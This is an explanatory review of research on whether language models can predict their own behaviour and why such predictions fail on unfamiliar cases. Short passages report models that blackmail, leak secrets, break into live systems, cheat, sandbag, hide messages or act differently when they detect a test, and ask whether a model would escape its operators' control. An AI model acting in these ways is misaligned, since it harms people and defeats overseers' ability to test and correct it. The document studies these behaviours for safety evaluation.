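# Out-of-distribution generalisation as a limit on language models predicting their own behaviour

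## What it means for a model to predict its own behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. A user or a program supplies a prompt, and the model produces a response. The prompt can be a question about the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would give up a correct answer if the user objected, or whether it would refuse a certain request. Researchers can check the model's answer by putting it in that situation and observing what it does.

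A self-prediction is a model's answer to such a question, given without first doing what the question asks about. It is scored against what the model does when it actually receives the prompt. Since 2024 several groups have trained models to make better self-predictions. The models improve on cases like those in their training data, but they have often improved much less, or not at all, on out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from the training cases rather than merely being absent from them. In one exception, *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour, and found substantial gains even on prompts from a source not used in training.

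### How a model produces a response

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This whole computation, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a response of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

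The choice of token depends on the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At temperature 1, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely, so the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same response every time.

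A language model turns text into scores using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next in a text more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with the answers the developers want. Prompting does not change the weights. Because a model uses the same weights for everything it does, fine-tuning it to answer questions about its behaviour can also change that behaviour, a side effect known as behavioural drift.

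### The task

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set up the task in a form that later studies have borrowed. Write M for the model, θ for its weights and x for a prompt, so that M(x) is the response that the model with those weights gives to x. A behaviour property g is the feature of the response that the model has to predict. The question q(x, g) is a second prompt, which quotes x and asks for g. Then:

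- the self-prediction is s = M(q(x, g));
- the correct answer is g(M(x));
- the score is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not, and accuracy is the average score over many prompts.

In one of their examples, x is a request to complete a sentence that begins "Early in 1931, the", and g is the second character of the response. At temperature 0, the model responds to x with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct answer is "i". In a separate conversation, the model receives q(x, g), which asks what the second character of its output would be if it had to complete that sentence. It scores 1 for answering "i" and 0 for answering "o", even though a completion beginning with "Soviet" would also have made sense. The question can't be answered from an encyclopaedia, because the correct answer depends on what this particular model writes.

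Asking for a property of the output, rather than the output itself, prevents the model from ignoring everything except x and responding to it as usual. Binder and colleagues also required the model to answer without writing any reasoning first. Otherwise, it could write out its response to x and read the property off that, instead of predicting it.

A model's prediction need not match its behaviour, because x and q(x, g) are different prompts and the network computes probabilities separately for each. According to the self-simulation hypothesis, a model processing q(x, g) internally computes its response to x and then extracts the property from that response. This would explain correct predictions, but an accuracy score cannot confirm it because the hypothesis concerns the network's internal computation.

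At higher temperatures there may be no single correct answer. Suppose g is the first letter of the next word in the toy example above. At temperature 1, "a" has probability 0.44 and "t" has 0.41, because "the" and "that" both begin with it. A model that always predicts "a" will be right 44 per cent of the time, and no other fixed answer does better. The fairer test compares the distribution of the model's self-predictions with the distribution of its actual behaviour. If a model names "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, then its self-predictions of the second character should put 70 per cent on "a".

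### Yardsticks

Self-prediction accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest is the most-common-answer baseline, which is the accuracy a predictor would reach by always guessing the model's most frequent answer. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80 per cent of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80 per cent of the time, so a model that predicts its own answers with 78 per cent accuracy does worse than the baseline.

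A model that beats this baseline is responding to the particular prompt. It may not have any special information about itself, because an outside observer that had studied its responses might do equally well. To test this with cross-prediction, researchers fine-tune a second model on the same number and kind of records of the first model's behaviour as the first model received, then have both predict the first model's behaviour on new prompts. If the first model predicts more accurately, this suggests that it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same records lacks. Binder and colleagues ran most of their pairs in both directions, so that one model's greater general ability could not explain the result.

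A model may predict its own behaviour better than other models do without having privileged access to itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recounts the argument of Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that every model resembles itself most. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed.

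Privileged access would matter for generalisation because a predictor that computes its own response can use the same method on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, whereas one that has only learned regularities from records should fail once those regularities stop holding. However, someone who needs a forecast needs it to be accurate and need not care where the accuracy comes from.

Many practical questions concern how often a model does something across many prompts, rather than how it responds to one. For these questions, researchers score the model's predictions by correlation across conditions. For example, in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, treating each subject of a multiple-choice exam as a condition. The model predicts the rate for each subject, and the score is the Pearson correlation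 r between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 when they have an exact increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If the measured rates in three subjects are 10, 20 and 40 per cent and the model predicts 5, 10 and 20, r is 1 even though the model understates its failings by half. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average error, both signed and absolute. A model that predicts 0 per cent for every subject may be close on average, but its predictions don't show which subjects are worse, so Blandfort and Pawar score it 0.

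Measured rates are uncertain. With 20 questions per subject, if a model's true rate is 30 per cent, the measured rate is typically off by about 10 percentage points. Even a flawless predictor would therefore fall short of r = 1, and the best score it could expect is called the noise ceiling. If the measured rate is the true rate plus independent noise, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, the share of variation in measured rates that comes from real differences between conditions. When half the variation is noise, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.24 is closer to the best achievable score under that ceiling than under one of 0.95. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulating repeated measurements, and they discard any pairing of model and evaluation whose ceiling is below 0.71.

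### Internal states and past answers

Self-prediction is easy to confuse with other tasks, such as reporting a present internal state. To test such reports, Lindsey takes a pattern of activity that a network shows when it processes some concept, such as text in capital letters, adds that pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. The correct answer in this experiment depends on the network's state at the moment of asking, whereas the correct answer to a self-prediction question depends on what the model would do in a different run, on a different prompt, that may never take place. Lindsey would keep the word "introspection" for reporting a present state and call self-prediction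 "self-modelling".

A model's ability to predict its own behaviour is not evidence that it can recognise its own internal states, or vice versa. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict itself by simulating its own response, and so have privileged access, without representing any of its internal states as its own. They also found that four openly available models often mistook a strange prompt for tampering with their activity, which suggests that the models detect little more than that something is unusual.

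Explaining a past answer is a different task, because the behaviour has already happened and usually nobody knows its true cause. Singh and colleagues cite the classic psychological finding that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour. One remedy is to turn the explanation into a prediction. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled it. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should fix the error, and with those names the model made it only once in 30 attempts. A model that has to say beforehand whether such an edit would change its behaviour is making a counterfactual prediction, which researchers can check even when they cannot check its explanation.

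### When a prediction would be worth having

In every example so far, the self-prediction was useless because one can get the answer by running the model. Binder and colleagues concede this about their own tasks, such as predicting the second character of a model's response. Karvonen and colleagues say the same of counterfactual prediction, where anyone with access to the model can make the edit and observe the result.

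Running a model also predicts its behaviour fairly well. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a not-yet-released OpenAI model write the next response. A grading model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the predicted rates correlated with the rates later observed in use at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, the method badly underestimated one kind of cheating, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the real figure was 35.2, mostly because the re-run did not reproduce the working environment faithfully. Still, where realistic prompts are available, there is little reason to ask the model to predict its own behaviour instead.

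Running the model is sometimes impractical because the behaviour is too rare to catch. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent of traffic. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses falls well below that threshold, but would still occur about a thousand times in a billion responses. Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which stronger public models have since overtaken, on 24 variants of scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die. Neither model misbehaved in 20 attempts at each variant. That result is compatible with an average misbehaviour rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, and it gives a predictor no variation to learn from.

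Rarity is less reassuring when one occurrence can do serious harm. *PosteriorBench* (2026) cites OpenAI models that broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Other situations are expensive to stage, such as a task that runs for days with many tools and several people. Some are too dangerous to stage at all. For example, nobody can safely test whether a model would escape its operators' control by giving it a real chance to do so. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

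Trustworthy self-predictions would be valuable for prompts on which running the model is infeasible, but training data is missing for those same prompts. A training example consists of a question q(x, g) and its correct answer g(M(x)), and obtaining that answer requires running the model M on the prompt x. The missing prompts also differ systematically from those in the training set, because the features that keep them out, such as high stakes, great length or an unusual opportunity, are quite likely to affect what the model does. Testing whether training worked on these prompts is infeasible for the same reason, since a test also needs correct answers.

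Parts of this problem can be avoided. Some expensive tasks are similar enough that a model trained on a thousand of them might predict its behaviour on the next without having to run it, and the next task would not be unfamiliar. Statistical methods can sometimes forecast rare behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to trigger a bad response, then used how the largest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many. The method doesn't ask the model about itself. Evaluators can also stage dangerous situations with fake tools and stakes, but models sometimes infer that they are being tested and act differently, so their behaviour may not match what they would do in a real situation.

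For the remaining cases, researchers have to train and test models on answers they can check and hope that the skill carries over to those they cannot. Karvonen and colleagues defend this approach as nearly unavoidable, and they regard failure on checkable cases as a bad sign for the harder ones. Success on checkable cases is weaker evidence, because it carries over only to the extent that the same factors drive behaviour in both.

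## What counts as out-of-distribution for a model's own behaviour

In machine learning, test cases can differ from training cases because the inputs have changed, the right answers have changed, or both. In self-prediction, the right answers change unusually easily because they depend on the behaviour of the same model that makes the predictions.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A predictor learns from pairs of an input *u* and a correct answer *y*. The probability of a pair is p(u, y) = p(u) p(y|u), which is how often the input occurs times how likely the answer is given that input. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in p(u, y) between one source of data and another. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) sorts shifts by which factor changes:

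- in covariate shift, p(u) changes and p(y|u) stays the same;
- in concept shift, p(u) stays the same and p(y|u) changes;
- in full shift, both change.

The survey calls concept shift "label shift", but *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) uses that term for a change in how common each answer is overall.

The survey's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Moving from software to mascara is a concept shift for a predictor given only the phrase. Adding the product's name to the input makes it a covariate shift, because the right answer for a given phrase and product stays the same.

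In self-prediction, the input is the question q(x, g), and the correct answer, g(M_θ(x)), depends on the weights θ of the model M_θ. While the weights, the sampling settings and the definition of g stay fixed, every question keeps its answer (or, above temperature 0, its distribution of answers), so any change in the mix of questions is a covariate shift. If further training changes the weights to θ′, the answer g(M_θ′(x)) may differ from g(M_θ(x)) for the same x, which is a concept shift.

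Retraining a language model can change the correct answers to questions about itself, a problem most predictors don't have. Retraining a model that recognises cats in photographs, for example, doesn't change which photographs contain cats. In behavioural drift, one case of this problem, researchers collect answers from the original weights θ₀ and fine-tune the model on them, which produces new weights θ₁. The correct answer is then g(M_θ₁(x)), so a model could reproduce every training answer and still be wrong about itself. Binder and colleagues noticed a slight change of this kind in their models, so when they trained a second model for cross-prediction, they gave it records of the fine-tuned model's behaviour rather than the original's.

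*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies cases where the right answer depends on a text X and also on variables Z that the predictor can't observe. The right answer stays the same given both X and Z, but it appears to change to someone who sees only X. By analogy, a model's weights can be treated as Z, since q(x, g) doesn't include them. Adding a version name to the question would formally restore covariate shift, as the product name did for the reviews, but it wouldn't help much. The corrections that Lin and colleagues discuss also require overlap, meaning that any combination of X and Z that can occur at test time must have been possible in training. Records from one set of weights don't meet this requirement for another set, because they contain no examples from it.

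A model predicting itself may have an advantage here because it answers q(x, g) using the new weights θ′. If it computes its own response to reach its answer, it doesn't need separate information about those weights. Changing the model is therefore a sharper test of the self-simulation hypothesis than changing the prompts.

### An example with even numbers

Suppose again that a model completes 80 per cent of number sequences with an even number. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Three predictors have to predict whether each answer will be even. The first has learned only to predict "even". The second has learned from records of the model which sequences lead to even answers, and is right 90 per cent of the time. The third computes what the model would currently do, but makes enough mistakes that it is also right 90 per cent of the time.

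| Percentage | Original prompts, original model | New prompts, original model | Original prompts, changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are even | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Accuracy of always saying "even" | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Accuracy of the predictor that learned from records | 90 | 90 | 58 |
| Accuracy of the predictor that tracks the model | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Most-common-answer baseline | 80 | 70 | 60 |

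The new prompts are sequences for which the model gives an even number only 30 per cent of the time. The accuracy of the predictor that always predicts "even" falls to 30 per cent. The other two stay at 90 per cent, assuming the patterns in the records also hold for the new sequences. If they don't, the predictor that relies on them will get worse too.

If the prompts are the original ones but fine-tuning turns half of the model's even answers odd, 40 out of every 100 answers change. The predictor that learned from records still predicts the old answers. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it is right on 54 of the 60 unchanged answers but on only 4 of the 40 changed ones, the 4 where it was wrong about the old model. Its accuracy is 58 per cent, slightly worse than always guessing "odd".

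Accuracy can also rise without the model getting better at predicting itself. If the model had given even answers to 95 per cent of the new sequences, always predicting "even" would have scored 95 per cent. Researchers therefore need to compare accuracy on new prompts with the most-common-answer baseline for those prompts, not with the baseline from training.

### Two training distributions

Whether a prompt is unfamiliar to a model depends on which training data it is compared with. The model learned its behaviour from pretraining, in which it learned to predict tokens in an enormous collection of text, and from further training that made it an assistant. It learned to predict that behaviour from a different dataset, usually much smaller, so a prompt can resemble the data behind one and not the other.

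| | Self-prediction training included similar questions | Self-prediction training did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour training included similar prompts** | The second character of a Wikipedia completion, after training on other Wikipedia completions | The sentiment of a film review that the model would write, after training only on one-word answers |
| **Behaviour training did not** | The model's choice in an exam question full of invented scientific terms, after training on other such questions | Whether the model would take a real chance to escape its operators' control |

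Mistakes about the Wikipedia completions have ordinary causes. The model may not have learned the task well, its responses may be partly random, or its behaviour may have drifted since researchers collected the training answers.

In the film review example, the model may well write reviews in a consistent way, but it has not been trained to answer questions about a review before writing it. Researchers can try to fix this by adding suitable examples to the self-prediction training, since they can generate as many as they like by running the model on requests for reviews.

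The exam question is a different problem, because the model's behaviour may have little pattern. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) uses questions of this sort, such as which "microphase label" a fictional classification scheme assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". No knowledge could determine the answer, so the model's choice may depend on incidental features such as the wording or the order of the options. A predictor that relies on regularities would then struggle even after seeing thousands of similar questions. Self-simulation might still work, because the same incidental features would affect it.

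The escape attempt combines both problems.

Unfamiliar behaviour is different from bad behaviour. If a model predicts that it will fail at an unfamiliar task and then fails, it has predicted its own behaviour correctly.

### Ways in which a case can differ

The mildest change is to the prompt alone. Binder and colleagues trained models on six datasets and tested them on six others, but used the same behaviour properties in both. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions had to predict the second character of the next animal it would name in a list. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) applies the term "out-of-distribution" to much smaller changes, such as adding an option that reads "The correct answer is A" to a multiple-choice question, or using a passage of 128 words when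 earlier passages had 10 to 64.

A new property changes g but not the model's response. For example, a model that has learned to predict the second character of its answer might have to predict whether the answer contains a number. If it predicts by computing M(x), it can reuse that computation and only needs to extract a different property, but if it has learned a separate rule for each property, the old rules won't help. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports an encouraging case in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to begin its responses with arbitrary words and could then answer questions about its first and second words, although its fine-tuning had included no such questions.

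The definition of a property can also change while its name stays the same. Whether a response counts as a refusal often depends on a grading model, and a stricter grader will count more refusals. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution, along with the model's goals and its interactions with users and tools. Replacing the grader produces a concept shift even if the model behaves the same.

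Ordinary prompts can lead to long responses. A request for a story may be as short as a request for a number, but the main character's name depends on choices the model makes as it writes. In tasks with several steps, tools also return results and users reply. The outcome then depends on x, the weights and everything the environment sends back, so the opening prompt doesn't determine the answer even at temperature 0. A model might complete a task on Monday and give up on Tuesday because a website is down. Blandfort and Pawar could show their models only the opening of such tasks, and they note that a model might predict badly there just because long interactions are hard to forecast, and not because it knows too little about itself.

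The level of description changes when a model has to predict a rate instead of a single response. For example, the rate at which it gives in to users' objections over a set of prompts C is the average of g(M(x)) over all x in C, where g is 1 if the model gives in and 0 if it doesn't. To predict this rate by self-simulation, the model would have to simulate its responses to many prompts and count the results before writing its first token. Blandfort and Pawar found that training on single responses did little to improve predictions of rates, and vice versa.

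Other questions about the model don't have the form g(M(x)). The model may have to tell whether it is currently in a test, or coordinate with a copy of itself without communicating. Binder and colleagues tried their trained models on a set of such tasks and saw consistent improvement only on one that closely resembled the training.

Training can carry over to new domains. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models new preferences by fine-tuning them on 5,000 example choices each, then trained them to report how heavily they weighed each attribute of the options. On held-out domains, the reports correlated with the measured preferences at about 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences they had before any of this training, in domains absent from all the fine-tuning: the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one case and from 0.40 to 0.70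 in the other. However, the questions in both training and testing were about the same type of general tendency, not about single responses.

Changes to a model's weights are the clearest source of concept shift. They may come from self-prediction training, an update to a commercial product, or a user fine-tuning the model for another purpose. Changes to settings can also cause it. Blandfort and Pawar observed that letting a model reason in writing before it answers can change its behaviour even when its weights stay the same. A model's self-predictions may or may not keep up with such changes. *Introspective Coupling* found that models' explanations of their behaviour followed changes in that behaviour, even though the explanations used in training described the original model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by training a single add-on that makes many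 differently fine-tuned models report what they have learned.

Finally, a situation may be real when the training questions only described it. When q(x, g) quotes the full prompt, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments, the model has all the information. But a description such as "a user insists that your correct answer is wrong" fits thousands of prompts, and the model may give in on some of them and not others. The correct answer therefore depends on which of those prompts occur. If real users are more persistent than the ones in the training examples, the correct answer changes even though the model's weights and its response to each prompt stay the same. This is a covariate shift if the input is the full prompt, and a concept shift if the input is the description. A model may also recognise a staged situation as a test, which Blandfort and Pawar say their controls can't detect.

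### Why the distance is hard to measure

The categories above describe what has changed, but not by how much. The size of the change could be estimated from how little the test prompts resemble the training data, but for most large models only the developer can inspect that data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a language model from scratch on simple generated stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adding mistakes to the test stories. This makes it fairly certain that the mistakes are unfamiliar to the model, but it limits the study to a toy model.

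Researchers who work with larger models often assume that their test is unfamiliar to the model. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* reviewed 619 experiments and found that these "assumed shifts" had become more common over the previous few years, especially when researchers tested pretrained models without fine-tuning them. Researchers studying self-prediction have a partial advantage, because they write the self-prediction training set themselves. But they don't know what the model's earlier training data contained about how AI assistants behave, so a question missing from their own set may still have a familiar answer.

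A dataset kept out of training can still resemble the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that matched benchmark problems in substance but not in wording. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. When all applied together, standard methods for removing test items from training data caught less than 1 per cent of the MBPP matches and about 11 per cent of the CodeForces ones.

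They also showed that an apparently fair test can mislead. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, improved its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen. It made little difference on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. Still, the model may have learned something about MuSR rather than about reasoning. A self-prediction test that holds out some prompts from each dataset has the same problem, so it is better to hold out whole datasets, as Binder and colleagues did.

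Leaving a whole category out of training may not be enough to make a test out-of-distribution. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which a model had to predict properties of materials from a group left out of its training, such as every material containing a particular chemical element. Most of the tests were easy. When one element was left out at a time, one neural network explained over 95 per cent of the variation in 85 per cent of the tests. The left-out materials mostly lay in regions that the remaining training data covered well. The hard tests, which included those leaving out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, mainly contained materials outside those regions, and on such tests more training data helped only slightly or made predictions worse. An average over all the tests would have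 greatly overstated how well the models handle unfamiliar materials.

Cross-prediction, in which a second model is trained only on records of the first model's behaviour, gives a rough check of whether a held-out dataset is out-of-distribution for self-prediction. If the second model predicts the first about as well on that dataset as on new examples from the training datasets, the regularities in the records also hold there. Accurate self-predictions on that dataset are then no evidence that the first model can predict itself when those regularities fail.

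Similarity between prompts is also a poor guide to similarity between responses. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined pairs of prompts with the same meaning. Let *h* be the list of numbers that represents a prompt at some layer of the network, Δh the difference between the two prompts' lists, and π the probability of a given next token. For small differences, approximately,

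|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖,

where ∇ log π measures how sensitive the log-probability is to small changes in *h*. If the network brought prompts with the same meaning together, ‖Δh‖ would shrink and the responses would have to be similar. Liu and Chu found the opposite. In one small Llama model, ‖Δh‖ grew from nearly 0 to about 70 between the first layer and the last, and the limit on the right-hand side grew with it. A loose limit only permits different responses and doesn't prove that they occur. However, when Liu and Chu forced the two lists to be equal at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, which suggests that the separation does contribute. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's much larger ones.

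They also found that the template around a question usually affected the model's scores more than the question did. This complicates self-prediction, because the same x always appears in two different templates. It is on its own when the model responds to it, and inside q(x, g) when the model predicts its response.

Conversely, prompts that look nothing alike can lead to the same behaviour, as when a model refuses both a request for malware and a request for a forged prescription. Similar text also doesn't imply similar difficulty. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, asked a model which of two internet forums a post came from, and then whether someone had written it before or after noon. The posts in both tasks were about equally similar to the model's training data, but the model did no better than chance on the second.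 Across a standard set of benchmark tasks, they found no significant correlation between accuracy and any of their measures of similarity, and most of the measures didn't correlate with one another. Similarity did matter when they held the task constant and translated it into other languages. Their models were small and are now old, but the forum example still shows that what one asks about a text can matter more than how familiar the text is, and the same applies to the choice of g in self-prediction.

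How far a dataset is out of distribution may depend on which model is responding to it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's underlying beliefs from some of its answers and uses them to predict its other decisions. In a domain the method had not been fitted to, its accuracy dropped significantly for less capable models, while more capable models behaved more consistently across domains. The predictions came from an outside method rather than the model itself, but the result suggests that the same held-out dataset can be much further out of distribution for a weak model than for a strong one.

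## Training a model to predict its own answers, and where it stopped working

*Looking Inward*, which Binder and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, first showed the limits of training models to predict themselves. The study used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, all now far behind the best models. Training helped these models predict their own short answers to new prompts, and most learned to predict themselves better than another model could. It helped little on tasks less like those in training, even when those tasks also seemed to depend on self-knowledge.

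### Training and test data

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model to answer roughly 30,000 questions about its own responses at temperature 0, without written reasoning. They trained on each example only once to discourage memorisation.

The behaviour properties, which were the same in training and testing, included the first, second or third character or word of the response, whether it began with a vowel, whether a number was even, whether the chosen option belonged to a given set, and whether the choice matched some attitude such as seeking wealth. The six held-out datasets were new, but each had a close relative among the six used in training:

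| Type of prompt | Training datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | Wikipedia | Stories |
| Continue a sequence | Countries, colours | Animals, English words |
| Answer a multiple-choice exam question | ARC | MMLU |
| Choose between two options in a dilemma | Seeking wealth, seeking power | Short-term reward, self-preservation |

The dilemmas came closest to testing a new property, because a model that had learned to predict whether it would choose the wealth-seeking option now had to predict whether it would choose the short-sighted one. Success on the other held-out datasets shows that the skill carries over to new prompts of familiar types, but not that it extends to new properties.

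### Gains on the held-out datasets

Training raised average accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent for GPT-4o, from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent for Llama 70B, and from 16.3 to 37.3 per cent for GPT-3.5. Before training, the models did about as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, which Binder and colleagues computed separately for each model, dataset and property.

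These averages mix yes-or-no questions with questions that have thousands of possible answers, so the results for single properties are more informative. GPT-4o improved from 19.0 to 49.8 per cent at predicting the second character of its response, and from 77.5 to 92.3 per cent at predicting whether its answer would be among certain options. It improved only from 7.4 to 8.8 per cent on the third word, although training had covered that property. GPT-3.5 got worse at predicting whether its number would be even, falling from 60.4 to 45.9 per cent.

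Part of the improvement probably has nothing to do with self-knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. A model that refuses half of the questions and gets half of the others right scores 25 per cent, and it could double its score just by answering every question with the same accuracy. The results held when Binder and colleagues resampled the prompts so that behaviour was about equally varied before and after training, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just due to the models' behaviour becoming more predictable.

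### Comparison with other models

Cross-prediction avoids the problem with refusals, because after fine-tuning both predictors answer nearly all the questions. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama 70B's behaviour, predicted that behaviour with 31.8 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5 per cent. In the other direction, Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4 per cent. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points, and it had no advantage on new prompts from the training datasets.

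More training data didn't close the gap. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000. Self-prediction seems to level off as well. In the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post announcing the results, one of the researchers said that in earlier, unreported experiments, more data stopped helping beyond a certain point. The researcher thought this suggested that training draws out an ability the model already has rather than building a new one. The plateau would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model soon learns the format of the task and then has nothing more to learn.

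Another commenter noticed that the cross-prediction questions addressed the second model as "you", although the correct answers described a different model, which might have put the second model at a disadvantage. Binder and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4 with questions that referred to "another model". GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.9 to 35.7 per cent, still far below the 48.6 per cent GPT-4 achieved when predicting itself.

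They also tested calibration by sampling responses at temperature 1, 20 times for each of 1,000 prompts, and comparing how often each property occurred with how often the model predicted it. For the second character of the next animal in a list, the average error in Llama 70B's predictions was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after it. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's answers, had an average error of 21.3. The training answers gave only the most likely property for each prompt, but the trained models also matched the frequencies of the second and third most likely ones. A predictor can learn something about these frequencies from the records by seeing how much the answers vary across similar prompts, but GPT-4o had the same records and learned little about the frequencies. The calibration results for other properties were similar when GPT-4o predicted itself and weaker for Llama.

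### Tasks on which training did not help

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicting its own sycophantic behaviour was no more accurate than another model predicting it, at 74.5 per cent against 76.5. Both figures are well above the 49 per cent average on the main test because a question about whether a model will be swayed has only two possible answers. On properties of this sort, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

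The models may have failed to predict whether "Are you sure?" would change their answers because the question involves more than one response. Before writing anything, a model that simulates itself has to work out its original answer, imagine the user's challenge, work out its reply and compare the two answers. The models also failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character.

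The trained models were then tested on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers facts about themselves and their circumstances. Accuracy rose from 26 to 41 per cent on the task most like the training, Predict Tokens, which is about the tokens the model would produce. The other tasks showed no consistent improvement, so the overall score stayed flat.

The training also did not help on a coordination test, in which copies of a model see different prompts and have to give the same answer without communicating. Good self-prediction should help here, since each copy could work out how it would answer the other's prompt. Binder and colleagues saw no benefit on tests of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or steganography (hiding messages in ordinary text) either.

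It isn't clear how much these failures reveal about self-prediction. To coordinate with its copy, a model must predict the copy's answer, but it must also realise that doing so would help and choose its own answer accordingly. Sandbagging and steganography require other skills as well, so a model could predict itself well and fail all three tests. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss because the test has the same form as the training task. In both, researchers ask the model how it would respond, then compare its prediction with what it does.

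### The inference from generalisation to introspection

Binder and colleagues treat success on held-out data as evidence of introspection, by which they mean access to facts about oneself that one couldn't derive from the training data. Their reasoning is that such access should survive a change in distribution better than learned correlations do, so a model that still predicts itself well after one is more likely to have it. How much more likely depends on the ratio

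P(success | access) / P(success | learned correlations).

If this ratio is 1, success is no evidence at all.

Success on the held-out datasets is strong evidence of privileged access only if a predictor relying on correlations would probably fail there, which requires the new cases to lack those correlations. Each held-out dataset resembled one used in training, so many correlations probably survived. A model that almost always picks the cautious option in dilemmas about power is likely to do so in dilemmas about survival too, and a predictor that has learned only this habit will be right about both. Li and colleagues found the same problem in work on materials, where leaving out a whole chemical element usually produced an easy test. Karvonen and colleagues later reported generalisation in a different self-prediction task without evidence of privileged access. Success on the held-out datasets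 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case for privileged access depends mostly on the comparison with a second model.

The probability on the left also needs to be high, but access may not be enough for a correct answer. The model has to compute its response, extract the right property from it, and recognise that the question calls for this. One of the researchers said in the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* that GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own responses fairly well when asked for them outright, but had trouble extracting properties from them. A sceptic thought that a model with real access would soon learn that its own response always led to the right answer, and would score far above 50 per cent. The reply was that simulating a response and reasoning about it in a single forward pass is hard, and that OpenAI's models weren't fully deterministic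 even at temperature 0, which limits how accurate any predictor can be.

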